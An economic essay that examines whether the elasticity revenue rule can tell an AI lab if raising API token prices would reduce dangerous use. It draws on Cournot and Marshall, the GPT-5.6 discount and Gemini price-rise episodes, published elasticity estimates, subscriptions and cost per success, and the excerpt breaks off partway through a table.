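# Whether the elasticity-revenue rule can tell an AI lab when higher API prices will reduce dangerous use

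## What the revenue rule says about quantity

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. The companies that build them, called labs, mostly keep the models on their own computers and sell access. A customer's software sends a request through a paid interface, the API (application programming interface), and receives the model's answer. Labs measure and bill this use by the token, which OpenAI describes as a small unit of information that its models process and generate. In English text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Input and output tokens have separate rates, and the customer's bill adds the two charges. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

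Anthropic warns on the same page that the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry could help someone mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build bioweapons. A lab in that position has several ways to limit the harm. One that looks simple is to raise the price, since people buy less of most things when they cost more. Under the revenue rule taught in economics textbooks, a price rise increases revenue when demand is inelastic and reduces it when demand is elastic. If a lab knew which kind of demand it faced, could it predict when a price rise would reduce dangerous use?

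"Elastic" and "inelastic" refer to the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. It is normally negative. Marshall, whose textbook *Principles of Economics* (1890) made the term standard, used the example of a tea buyer. If the buyer would take much more tea when the price falls from 16 to 15 pence a pound, the same buyer would take much less when it rises from 15 to 16, and the demand is elastic. In modern usage, demand is elastic when quantity changes by a larger percentage than price (an elasticity below −1) and inelastic when quantity changes by a smaller percentage (between −1 and 0).

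Under both elastic and inelastic demand, customers use less when the price rises, whether revenue goes up or down. So a lab that looks only at the direction of the revenue change can learn something about how far use fell, but not whether it fell.

### Deriving the rule

Revenue R is the price P multiplied by the quantity Q, and Q itself depends on P. Differentiating R = PQ with respect to price gives

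dR/dP = Q + P(dQ/dP)

The first term is the extra money from units that still sell. The second is negative, and is the money lost on units that no longer do. The elasticity e equals (dQ/dP)(P/Q), so P(dQ/dP) is the same thing as eQ, and the expression becomes

dR/dP = Q(1 + e)

Since Q is positive, the sign of 1 + e determines whether revenue rises or falls with price. An elasticity of −0.5 makes 1 + e equal to 0.5, so revenue rises with price. An elasticity of −2 makes it −1, so revenue falls as price rises. At an elasticity of exactly −1, a small price change leaves revenue unchanged.

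The matching expression for quantity is dQ/dP = eQ/P, which is negative for every negative e. A price increase therefore reduces quantity at any negative e, including on both sides of −1, where the effect on revenue changes sign.

Macmillan's *What the Price Elasticity of Demand Tells Us*, a page from an economics textbook, illustrates this with a toll bridge. The toll rises from $0.90 to $1.10, and the textbook gives the daily traffic under three demand curves. Revenue is the toll multiplied by the traffic.

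| Demand | Elasticity | Cars before | Cars after | Revenue before | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inelastic | −0.5 | 1,050 | 950 | $945 | $1,045 |
| Unit-elastic | −1 | 1,100 | 900 | $990 | $990 |
| Elastic | −2 | 1,200 | 800 | $1,080 | $880 |

The toll increase counts as 20% because the textbook measures each percentage change against the average of the old and new values. Fewer cars cross the bridge in every row, whether revenue rises by $100, stays level or falls by $200.

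The rule predates the economic term "elasticity". In *Researches into the mathematical principles* (1838), the French mathematician Cournot wrote annual sales as a function of price, F(p), and revenue as pF(p). Revenue is zero when the good is free and when the price is so high that nobody buys, so it must peak somewhere in between. Cournot imagined the owner of a mineral spring with unique healing properties, who could charge 100 francs a litre but would soon see how few people paid it and gradually lower the price until revenue was greatest. If the price instead starts very low and rises, revenue climbs, peaks and then declines, while sales fall the entire way.

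Cournot wanted to use the rule to sort goods. He thought statisticians should put every important article into one of two classes, according to whether its current price was below or above the price that maximizes revenue. His test needs only two observations. It compares the drop in sales divided by the rise in price with the original sales divided by the original price. If the first number is smaller, the price rise has increased revenue. In his sugar example, consumption in a country like France drops from 100 million kilograms to 99 million when the price goes from 2 francs to 2.10. The first number is 10 million and the second is 50 million, and revenue rises from 200 million francs to 207.9 million. The test shows a seller whether the price is below or above the revenue-maximizing price, but it doesn't show whether a drop of a million kilograms in consumption is large.

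### How far total volume can have fallen

A rise in revenue after a price increase limits how far quantity can have fallen. Suppose a lab multiplies its price by k. The ratio of new revenue to old is then k times the ratio of new volume to old. If revenue rose, that product is greater than one, so the new volume is more than 1/k of the old.

If doubling the price (k = 2) raises revenue, volume has fallen by less than half. If a 10% price rise increases revenue, volume has fallen by less than 9.1%. The limit is a third for a 50% rise and 90% for a tenfold rise. The bound gets looser as the price rise gets bigger, so it is least informative for the large rises that a lab using price as a safety measure would presumably want. When revenue falls, the bound reverses, so a doubling of price that reduces revenue has cut total use by more than half.

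Cournot used firewood as an example of a good whose revenue rises with its price. He thought its price could probably double long before people burned half as much, since many households would cut other spending before they went without. If the price did double, revenue would rise whether households burned 5% less wood or 45% less, so the rise in revenue would not show how far consumption had fallen.

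Unlike the derivative, this bound holds for price changes of any size and for any demand curve, because it is only arithmetic. Someone who also knows the size of the revenue change can calculate the exact change in volume. If price rises by 10% and revenue by 4.5%, volume must be 1.045/1.1, or 95%, of its old level. This could help an outsider, such as a regulator who sees a lab's accounts and price list but not its usage records. The lab itself has little need of it, because it bills by the token and has already counted them. The rule also helps little with forecasting. To predict whether revenue will rise or fall, the lab needs an estimate of the elasticity, and multiplying that estimate by the percentage change in price already gives the approximate percentage change in volume.

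All this assumes that demand slopes downward, meaning that people buy less at a higher price. Cournot assumed this too, and *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), which models the economics of selling a language model's output by the token, states the assumption explicitly. There are a few exceptions, such as luxuries that some people buy for display because they are expensive, but API tokens seem unlikely to be one.

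### Total volume and misuse volume

So far, "use" has meant tokens of every kind. A lab worried about access to dangerous capabilities could be concerned with either total volume or misuse volume. Total volume is all use of a model that has such capabilities. Misuse volume is the part of total volume in which someone with harmful aims gets help from one of those capabilities. The bound applies to total volume.

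Total volume can fall without any fall in dangerous use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the same model line, in June 2026, it passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had carried out a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Every token of that job counts toward total volume. If a higher price had led Stripe to do the work by hand, access to a model with dangerous capabilities would have fallen in the first sense, but nobody would have been safer.

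A lab cannot tell from its usage data how much of its total volume is misuse, because the same request can be legitimate or harmful. Anthropic observed at the launch that queries that are beneficial from security professionals and biology researchers could be dangerous from malicious actors. A lab can count the requests that its safeguards flag, where safeguards are the measures that refuse, block, reroute or monitor harmful requests. On Fable 5, they passed flagged requests to a less capable model. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic had tuned them cautiously and acknowledged that some of what they caught was harmless.

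The flagged share also changes when the lab adjusts the filter. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that cut biology-related reroutings by about 85% in the company's testing. The people asking about biology had presumably not changed. Anyone using flagged biology requests to measure biological misuse would have recorded a large drop in misuse, although the update had mostly let people ask ordinary questions again, such as questions about their lab results.

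A different restriction gives a better sense of how small a narrow category of use can be. Anthropic also limited what Fable 5 would do for people developing frontier AI models, and estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026), coming from fewer than 0.1% of organizations (Willison, 2026). This restriction doesn't concern cyberattacks or pathogens, and much of the affected work may be innocent, but the estimate makes a misuse share of a tenth of a percent seem reasonable to use in calculations.

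Published accounts of actual misuse do not establish what percentage of tokens goes to dangerous use either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and European governments and a series of data thefts followed by extortion. Anthropic selected them as the most notable and novel cases and cautions that they are not typical. All but one involved its less capable models. The exception was a case of distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output.

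### Why misuse vanishes in the average

Call the misuse share s. Benign volume is then a fraction 1 − s of the total, and each part has its own elasticity. A 1% price rise changes benign volume by e_benign percent, which is (1 − s)e_benign percent of the total, and it changes misuse volume by e_misuse percent, which is s e_misuse percent of the total. Adding the two gives the elasticity of everything the lab sells:

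e = (1 − s)e_benign + s e_misuse

Marshall did the same kind of addition in a note on the demand for peas. At 1½ pence a pound, his rich, middle-class and poor buyers purchase 1,000, 4,000 and 5,000 pounds. At 2 pence, they purchase 800, 2,500 and 1,700. When the price rises by a third, total purchases halve from 10,000 pounds to 5,000, and the sellers' revenue drops from 15,000 pence to 10,000. Total demand is therefore elastic, as the revenue rule implies. Yet the rich cut back by only a fifth and spend more on peas than before. A seller who wanted to know how the rich responded would have to examine their purchases separately, and Marshall advised considering one class of society at a time.

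Studies of the AI market find similar differences between groups. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, finds that demand is inelastic overall, although many hobbyists choose cheap models and businesses with critical tasks will pay high prices. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) sorts buyers into four tiers, from independent developers, who are very sensitive to price, to industrial systems that need answers in real time and are hardly sensitive at all. As the insensitive tiers grow, the market as a whole becomes less elastic. These tiers are large enough to shift the market's average elasticity, but people with harmful aims are too small a group to do so if they account for one token in a thousand.

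If s = 0.1%, changing e_misuse from 0, where misusers ignore the price, to −5, where a 10% price rise removes well over a third of their use, shifts the elasticity of total demand by 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. After a 10% price rise, revenue in the two cases differs by about 0.04%. No lab could distinguish that difference from ordinary variation in its sales.

Using the formula backwards, to find e_misuse from the other quantities, is worse. The lab would subtract (1 − s)e_benign from e and divide the result by s. With s at 0.001, dividing multiplies any error in that result by a thousand. A lab that knew its overall elasticity perfectly but had the benign elasticity wrong by only 0.01 would get the misuse elasticity wrong by about 10. Even if misuse were ten times as common, at 1% of tokens, the error would be about 1, which is the difference between misusers who don't respond to price at all and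 misusers who cut their use by about 1% for each 1% rise in price.

The bound on total volume also doesn't carry over to misuse. Suppose total volume falls by 5% and misuse was 0.1% of the original volume. Misuse could have disappeared, stayed the same or grown, because a very small difference in benign use would produce the same total in each case.

### Two price rises

Two worked examples show how badly revenue can mislead. In each, a lab raises its price by 10%, and misuse starts at 0.1% of tokens. Each group's elasticity stays constant over the price change, so its volume is multiplied by 1.1 raised to the power of its elasticity.

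| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Benign elasticity | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Misuse elasticity | −0.1 | −3 |
| Change in total volume | −10.8% | −4.7% |
| Change in revenue | −1.9% | +4.9% |
| Change in misuse volume | −0.9% | −24.9% |

At the first lab, revenue falls by about 2% and misuse by only about 1%. A manager applying the rule would correctly conclude that demand is elastic, but might overestimate how much safety the company gained in exchange for the lost income. If the lab was selling a trillion tokens a month, including a billion for misuse, its monthly sales fall by 108 billion tokens, of which fewer than 10 million were for misuse. Misuse rises from 0.10% to 0.11% of sales because harmless use fell by a larger percentage.

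At the second lab, revenue rises by about 5%, and the same manager would conclude that customers barely reacted. That is true of most customers, but misuse has fallen by a quarter, or about 249 million tokens a month on the same scale.

These elasticities are invented and were chosen to make the ranking come out backwards. Other pairs would rank correctly. If misusers responded to price roughly as other customers do, a lab could use the overall elasticity to make a decent forecast of misuse. This is plausible, since misusers on ordinary accounts pay the same rates as other customers and can look at the same rival products. But misusers also face effort, delay and the risk of being caught, and the token bill may be a small part of that total burden. Their budgets differ too. Marshall remarked that a price that shuts out a poor man may scarcely be felt by a rich one, and people with harmful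 aims presumably include both. Whether misusers respond to price as other customers do can't be derived from R = PQ and has to be settled with evidence about misusers.

If misuse demand slopes downward at all, a price rise reduces misuse at both labs, whatever happens to revenue. The reduction could be anywhere from negligible to nearly total.

### What the rule assumes

Even for total volume, the rule holds only when one product is sold at one price to buyers who pay that price, and nothing else changes. The API market does not meet these conditions very well.

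When a lab replaces a model, the price and the quality can change together. Fable 5.2 came out at $8 and $40, 20% less than Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. It was also a better model, scoring 69.9% on the coding test FrontierSWE v2 against 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic. If customers then bought more tokens, the lower price and the higher quality each caused part of the increase, and sales figures alone cannot separate the two effects. A token from the newer model may also do more work than a token from the older one. Marshall had the same problem measuring tea consumption. The British had switched from Chinese leaf to stronger Indian leaf, so real consumption had grown by more than the recorded weight.

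The P in R = PQ has to be some kind of average, because a single model can have several prices. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but only 40 cents per million for cached input, which is text that the model has recently processed and can reuse. OpenAI also has one schedule at half the standard rates and another, for the fastest service, at three times the standard rates. The average can change even when the listed prices do not. A customer who sends a million fresh input tokens pays $8. If the customer reorganises the work so that 900,000 of them come from the cache, the charge falls to $1.16 (leaving aside the fee for storing the text), and the average price falls by 85%.

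Some users do not pay the token price. A subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays nothing extra for the next request within the plan's limits, and someone who has stolen another customer's access does not pay for its use. Marshall noticed the effect of flat charges on water use. Households on a meter with a low rate used about as much as they felt inclined to. Those on a fixed annual charge used water for every purpose until they wanted no more, and a higher metered rate would not have changed how much they used.

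The rule also assumes that everything else stays the same. Marshall wrote that "other things seldom are equal" over periods long enough to collect good statistics. He also warned that people take time to respond. When wood and charcoal became expensive in England, households were slow to get used to coal and adapt their fireplaces. A lab that compares the month before a price rise with the month after will miss any customers who are still rewriting their software to use something else. If it waits a year, it will have changed the model, the safeguards and quite possibly the price again. When those customers do leave, the lab will see only that its own volume has fallen, not whether they have stopped altogether or moved to a competitor.

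The last condition, which fits misuse worst, is that quantity changes gradually as the price changes. Cournot justified this by the size of the market: with enough buyers in different circumstances, even a small price change will alter what some of them buy. He admitted that this might fail where buyers are few, and gave the example of a household that burns the same amount of firewood at 10 francs as at 15, then suddenly cuts down once the price passes 15. A lab's ordinary customers are numerous enough for the condition to hold approximately, but the people capable of doing serious damage with a frontier model may not be. If most of the dangerous use comes from a handful of groups, each with its own spending limit, a 10% price rise could leave misuse unchanged or remove most of it, depending on whether two or three of those groups were close to their limit.

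## What real price changes did to API use

In July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of its GPT-5.6 model for general sale: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, the mid-range; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Less than three weeks later, OpenRouter customers could buy two of them at a steep discount. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports how daily token use changed during the offer and just after it, which makes the episode a good case for applying the revenue rule to real numbers.

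### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Prices fell in two steps. From July 27, Terra and Luna were half price through OpenRouter. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices, Luna's by roughly 80% and Terra's by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The two reductions multiplied, so Luna then cost a tenth of its launch price and Terra two fifths. The half-price offer ended after August 14, but the lower list prices stayed. The table shows prices in dollars per million input and output tokens, starting from the launch prices that Willison (2026) recorded.

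| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9–26 | $1 / $6 | $2.50 / $15 | $5 / $30 |
| July 27–29 | $0.50 / $3 | $1.25 / $7.50 | $5 / $30 |
| July 30 – August 14 | $0.10 / $0.60 | $1 / $6 | $5 / $30 |
| August 15–16 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2 / $12 | $5 / $30 |

During the 19 days of the offer, average daily token use was 13.8 times its earlier level for Luna, 5.6 times for Terra, and 1.1 times for Sol, which had no discount.

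Users' spending therefore rose to 1.4 times its earlier level on Luna (0.1 × 13.8) and 2.2 times on Terra (0.4 × 5.6). These figures assume that customers kept the same mix of input, cached and output tokens. They are minimums because the discount was only 50% for the first three days. If customers had used the same number of tokens on every day of the offer, spending on each model would have been about 2.3 times its earlier level.

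Elasticity needs a little care here. Dividing Luna's 1,280% rise in tokens by the 90% price cut gives −14, which is meaningless, because the definition applies to small changes. If the elasticity stays constant over the whole change, as in the two worked examples above, then

e = ln(quantity ratio) / ln(price ratio)

The elasticity is ln 13.8 / ln 0.1, or −1.1, for Luna and ln 5.6 / ln 0.4, or −1.9, for Terra. Adjusting for the three days at half price, assuming use was spread evenly, changes the estimates to about −1.4 for Luna and −2.0 for Terra. Demand looks elastic for both models, which fits the rise in spending. On this evidence, a lab might expect a 10% price rise to cut use by 10% to 17% and lose it some revenue.

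### Growth or a response to price

The baseline is the weak point. OpenRouter compared the offer period with July 8 to July 26, but the models only launched on July 9. The "before" figure therefore averages each model's first 18 days on general sale and the day before its general release.

New models can gain users very quickly at a constant price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied the market for language models using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft. None of the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February. Companies with closed models rarely change prices after launch, so price cuts can't explain most of that turnover. Some of the growth in Luna and Terra would presumably have happened at full price.

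Sol gives a rough idea of how much use would have grown without a price cut. It came from the same company and launched on the same day, and its use rose from 71.2 billion tokens a day to 79.1 billion. Dividing Sol's 11% growth out of the other two increases hardly changes the elasticities, which become −1.1 and −1.8. Sol is an imperfect comparison, though, because some customers who would have chosen it may have taken discounted Terra instead, which would hold Sol's growth down. A cheap model may also catch on at a different pace from an expensive one.

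There is better evidence that the discounts mattered. Sol also received a 50% discount on August 17, and its use, which had been almost flat for weeks, jumped immediately. Use of three models rose sharply on the days their prices fell, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The discounts clearly raised use on OpenRouter, though the size of the effect is much less certain than the multiples suggest.

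Use after the Terra and Luna offer ended is harder to reconcile with the elasticities. Both prices doubled overnight, which should have cut use by 53% at an elasticity of −1.1 and by 73% at −1.9. Instead, combined use from August 15 to 20 averaged 1.38 times its level during the offer. The same formula then gives an elasticity of about +0.5, as if customers bought more because the price had gone up. Spending would have risen to about 2.8 times its level during the offer.

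A manager who applied the revenue rule to that week would conclude that demand was inelastic, after concluding from the price cut less than three weeks earlier that it was elastic. The more likely explanation is that use was still growing. The average for the offer also includes its first days, when fewer people were using the models, so use may well have dropped on August 15 and still stayed above that average.

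OpenRouter attributed the higher volume "mostly" to "a few whales", meaning a few very large users. But of the more than 100,000 customers who had used Terra or Luna during the offer, only about 32% used either model in the six days afterwards, and 18% used them at the same pace or faster. Some of the others may have come back later. But OpenRouter left "churned" accounts out of its data, and if these included customers who quit when the offer ended, the true retention rate was even lower.

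So total use rose by more than a third while about two thirds of the customers stopped, at least for the week. Most misusers stopped too if they behaved like typical customers, but misuse could have grown along with the total if even one of them was among the heaviest users.

### Where the extra tokens came from

Terra and Luna's combined share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. Other companies' models lost 5.3 points, about three quarters of that gain, and OpenAI's other models lost most of the rest.

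Competitors' token volume seems to have grown even as their share fell. OpenAI's total share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, a factor of 1.75, while its token volume nearly doubled. All use on OpenRouter must therefore have grown by up to about 15%, and competitors' volume by up to about 8%. Competitors might have grown faster without the discounts, so Terra and Luna probably took some work from them, but the shares alone are not enough to work out how much.

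The measured response depends heavily on what counts as the product:

| Product | Daily tokens during the offer, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Luna | 13.8 times |
| Terra | 5.6 times |
| All OpenAI models | Nearly 2 times |
| All models on OpenRouter | Up to about 1.15 times |

The bottom row matters most to a lab that wants to reduce dangerous use worldwide, and it shows by far the smallest increase. Part of that increase would have happened anyway, because the platform was growing quickly. If most customers who respond to price only move between models, a price rise at one lab will shift use to its competitors much more than it reduces use overall.

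OpenRouter is also only one route to these models. A customer who had been buying Luna directly from OpenAI at list price could have halved the bill by sending the same requests through OpenRouter. OpenRouter would have recorded those tokens as growth, but OpenAI would have sold nothing extra. When Sol later went to half price on OpenRouter, a competing service made the same offer from the same day (Zheng, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol is 50% off on AI Gateway for the next month*), so customers of both services had less reason to switch between them. Only OpenAI can add up its sales across every channel.

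Companies also choose when to change prices, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder to trust. Axios noted that price cuts often come months after a launch, while this one took three weeks, and that cheaper Chinese models had put OpenAI under pressure. OpenAI gave falling costs as a reason. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes engineering work that helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and presents the new prices as a way to make high-volume work economical. A company trying to win high-volume customers will probably also advertise and add capacity, so the token count reflects those efforts as well as the price.

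### Other estimates of elasticity

Demirer and colleagues tried to get around these problems by comparing many prices at once. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies often host the same model at different prices, so comparing hosts holds the model's quality constant. The data contain 32,539 observations, each giving one host's token count for one model on one day.

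The estimate depends heavily on what the comparison controls for. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of −0.55 when they controlled only for the date and measures such as speed. That figure understates the effect of price because better models tend to cost more and attract more users. When the researchers compared hosts of the same model, the elasticity was −1.08. Their preferred estimate, −1.11, also controls for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity.

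The standard error on that last figure is 0.22, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to −1.5, which includes both inelastic and elastic demand. Although the estimate uses tens of thousands of observations, a host cannot tell from it whether raising its price would increase or reduce its revenue.

The estimate also applies to hosts rather than models. A customer who leaves an expensive host can get the same model, with any dangerous capabilities it has, from a cheaper one. Some of the switching may be automatic, because OpenRouter can choose the host for the customer, partly on price. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of total demand to be substantially smaller.

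They concluded that the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount consumed, is unlikely to hold for AI in the short run. They left open that it might hold over several years as firms work out how to use the technology. In their framework, the paradox requires an elasticity more negative than −1, the same threshold as in the revenue rule. OpenRouter also invoked the Jevons paradox when discussing the GPT-5.6 discounts, but reached the opposite view. The two views don't really conflict, because a model that takes customers from other models can have very elastic demand even if the market as a whole does not.

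Comparisons between different models give much smaller elasticities. In *State of AI*, the study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. Differences in quality could explain most of the gap between this and −1.11. If one model costs ten times as much as another and gets the same use, customers may still care a great deal about price but think the better model is worth it.

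Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, found that tasks costing 1% more appear about 0.29% less often. But this figure compares different tasks, so it doesn't measure how use responds to a change in Anthropic's prices. Tasks differ in cost largely because some need more text than others, and people may do the longer ones less often because there is less demand for them, whatever they cost.

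EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports the platform OpenRouter's own elasticity measure, without the minus sign. It was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16. A lab planning a 10% price rise would have forecast a 41% drop in use from the second-quarter figure and an 11% drop from the latest one. Customers' sensitivity to price can hardly have changed that much in six months, so the measure probably reflects other things that were changing at the same time.

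OpenRouter's own annual report, *State of AI, 2026* (2026), shows how large those other changes were. From early January to late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold and the average price per token fell by 84%. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about −2.2. But over roughly the same period, the share of tokens used by software agents, which call a model many times to finish a task, rose from a fifth to about four fifths. The share from open-weight models rose from 31% to 78%. When customers move to cheaper models, the average price falls even if no seller changes a price. In that case, customers' choices change the average price, whereas an elasticity is supposed to measure how a price change affects customers' choices.

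The next table lists the estimates and how much use would fall under each if a lab doubled its price and the elasticity stayed constant.

| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Drop in use if price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models | −0.05 to −0.07 | 3–5% |
| Economic Index | Different tasks | −0.29 | 18% |
| Luna discount | One model before and during an offer | −1.1 | 53% |
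| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | −1.11 | 54% |
| OpenRouter's measure, fourth quarter | One platform over time | −1.2 | 56% |
| Terra discount | One model before and during an offer | −1.9 | 73% |

The six estimates measure different elasticities. Demand for one host's copy of a model should be more elastic than demand for the model overall, which should be more elastic than demand for AI in general, because customers have fewer alternatives to a wider category. The comparisons between models and between tasks also mix the effect of price with that of quality or job size. A lab pricing a closed frontier model needs the elasticity of demand for that model across all the places it is sold, which none of the six estimates measures.

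### Misuse in these data

None of the estimates separates harmful use from harmless use, and misuse is especially hard to see in OpenRouter's data on the GPT-5.6 discounts. OpenRouter removed banned accounts before it calculated the discounts' effect, which is sensible for a study of ordinary customers. But services ban people for abuse, among other reasons, so the removed accounts probably included some of the misusers OpenRouter had caught, and any misusers left in the data were ones it had not caught.

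The estimates also come largely from the less worrying models. Luna and Terra are weaker than Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 that a lab with safety concerns would presumably worry about most. OpenAI first gave the series only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. Sol's price didn't change until August 17, and OpenRouter described how use responded without giving a multiple. Demirer and colleagues used only open-weight models because closed ones cost nearly the same from every host.

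These data don't show whether demand for misuse is more or less elastic than the figures above. It could be less elastic, because someone who wants a particular dangerous capability may have few models to choose from, while someone who wants a document translated has hundreds. It could be more elastic among amateurs who are only trying things out and would give up if it became expensive.

### Google's price rise

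A planned price rise should be more informative than a discount on a new model, and Google scheduled a large one for December 1, 2026. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* listed two of its strongest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through November 30, and at $4 and $20 afterwards. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* that the rise took effect on schedule. The price of a typical request from a coding agent, with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, rose from 9 cents to 18.

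In Estadão's *Google dobra preços de API do Gemini 4 Carbon e Argon*, a Google spokesperson describes the doubled API prices as the planned end of a 50% introductory discount. Alan Lui, an analyst in the article, says that most AI price changes this year have been cuts, so a doubling for an existing model is unusual. Data on use after the doubling could eventually narrow the range in the table above, which runs from a 3% drop in use to a 73% drop.

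Public usage figures do not yet show the effect of the price change. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* covers the week to December 7, but no Gemini 4 model is among the ten most used, and the tenth had 3.7 trillion tokens. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* estimates tokens for individual Gemini 4 models, but only up to November 27. Google has the usage figures and could compare the two weeks on either side of the change.

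Even Google would need to be careful with that comparison, because customers knew the date in advance and could bring work forward. On November 30, the last day of the lower prices, Google's models drew more spending on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). That could be a last-minute rush or growing popularity. If it was a rush, December's figures will exaggerate how much use the higher price prevented. The week before the rise also included Thanksgiving, when many American customers would have been away.

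Use of Claude Opus 5.5, which now costs the same per token as Carbon, rose by 46% on OpenRouter in the week to December 7. Some of that increase may have come from customers leaving Google. But use of Hy4 flash, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, fell by 65% in the same week, so swings this large may have nothing to do with Gemini. Customers who prefer to stay with Google also have a new reason to switch from Carbon to Gemini 4 Neon, which cost 50% more than Carbon before December 1 and now costs 25% less.

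A customer can also pay less for Carbon by reusing more text from the cache, which Google bills at a twentieth of the normal input rate. Vantage estimates that about 81% of Carbon's input tokens came from the cache, compared with 93% for Neon. At the old prices and an 81% cache rate, Carbon's input cost an average of 46 cents per million tokens. If a customer raised the cache rate to 93%, input would cost about the same at the new prices, although output would still cost twice as much.

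There is little time to measure these effects cleanly, because Google will redirect every Argon request to Carbon from December 15. Carbon's token count will then rise for a reason unrelated to its price. It will probably rise by more than Argon's falls, because Google says Argon uses fewer tokens per turn, as Willison noted at the launch.

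## Why the price of a token is not the price of a result

Customers buy tokens to get work done, and models differ widely in how many tokens the same work takes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes what it costs to run its benchmark on each model, and Willison compared those totals when Gemini 4 Argon launched. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same listed prices, but the benchmark cost $5,324 to run on Astra and $13,129 on Fable 5.1. Argon's listed prices were a fifth of theirs, but the benchmark cost $2,407 to run on it, nearly half as much as on Astra.

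Like any other customer, someone who wants to break into a network cares about the cost of a successful result, in this case a break-in. That cost can fall while the price of a token rises.

### What a customer pays for

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists several rates for Fable 5.2. A million tokens cost $8 as input and $40 as output. Storing text in the cache for reuse costs $10 per million tokens for five minutes or $16 for an hour, plus 20 cents per million each time the model reads it back. Anthropic halves its rates for batch work, which can wait, and doubles them for its fastest service. The cache and batch discounts combine, so a million tokens from this model can cost anything from 10 cents for cached text read in a batch to $80 for output from the fastest service.

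Customers also pay for text they may never see. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs charge for these reasoning tokens at the output rate. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of what such models cost to run, found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens.

Labs often let the customer choose how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI's token prices were 20% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than for the older GPT-6 Astra. Yet the cost of Willison's standard test, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, fell from 18 cents to 12 cents at the "high" effort setting and rose from 63 cents to 89 cents at "max". One drawing per setting is thin evidence. Stronger evidence comes from research by Chen and colleagues, cited in *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026), in which ranking models by listed price gave the wrong order of actual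 cost in about a third of 336 comparisons.

### Subscriptions

*How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) describes Anthropic's monthly plans, which run from $20 to $200 and differ mainly in how much use they allow. Even if the API price doubles, a subscriber pays nothing for one more request until the allowance runs out.

Subscription allowances can be generous. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) accounts for every token used in a two-month calculation that physicists carried out with AI agents under a subscription. At list prices, the tokens would have cost roughly as much as the project's main computing campaign, which the paper puts at $6,000 to $20,000.

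A higher API price can push people onto a flat-rate plan, where extra requests are free. Suppose someone spends $150 a month on the API and the lab doubles its prices. The same work would now cost $300, so the customer moves to a $200 monthly plan that covers it. The lab earns a third more from this customer, while the customer's recorded API use drops to zero. Actual use hasn't fallen, and without a charge for each request it may well grow.

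There are exceptions. GitHub Copilot, which resells other companies' models, lets subscribers exceed their allowance at a fixed price per request. According to the AI vendor EvoLink, subscribers who wanted Fable 5 after July 12, 2026 had to buy separate credits at standard API rates. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving subscribers on their larger plans between $100 and $500 a month in expiring API credits. When API prices rise, those credits buy fewer tokens, but a subscriber who never uses them up won't notice.

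### Cost per success

A better measure of what a user pays for a result is the cost per success:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

The cost of an attempt is divided by its chance of success because a user may need several attempts to get one result. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, a user needs five on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the expected cost of a success in the same way for language models and points out that it becomes infinite when the chance is zero. A discount therefore can't make a job affordable if the model is unable to do it.

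Suppose a lab replaces its model with one that costs twice as much per token, uses half as many tokens per attempt, and succeeds twice as often.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $20 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% |
| Cost per attempt | $10 | $10 |
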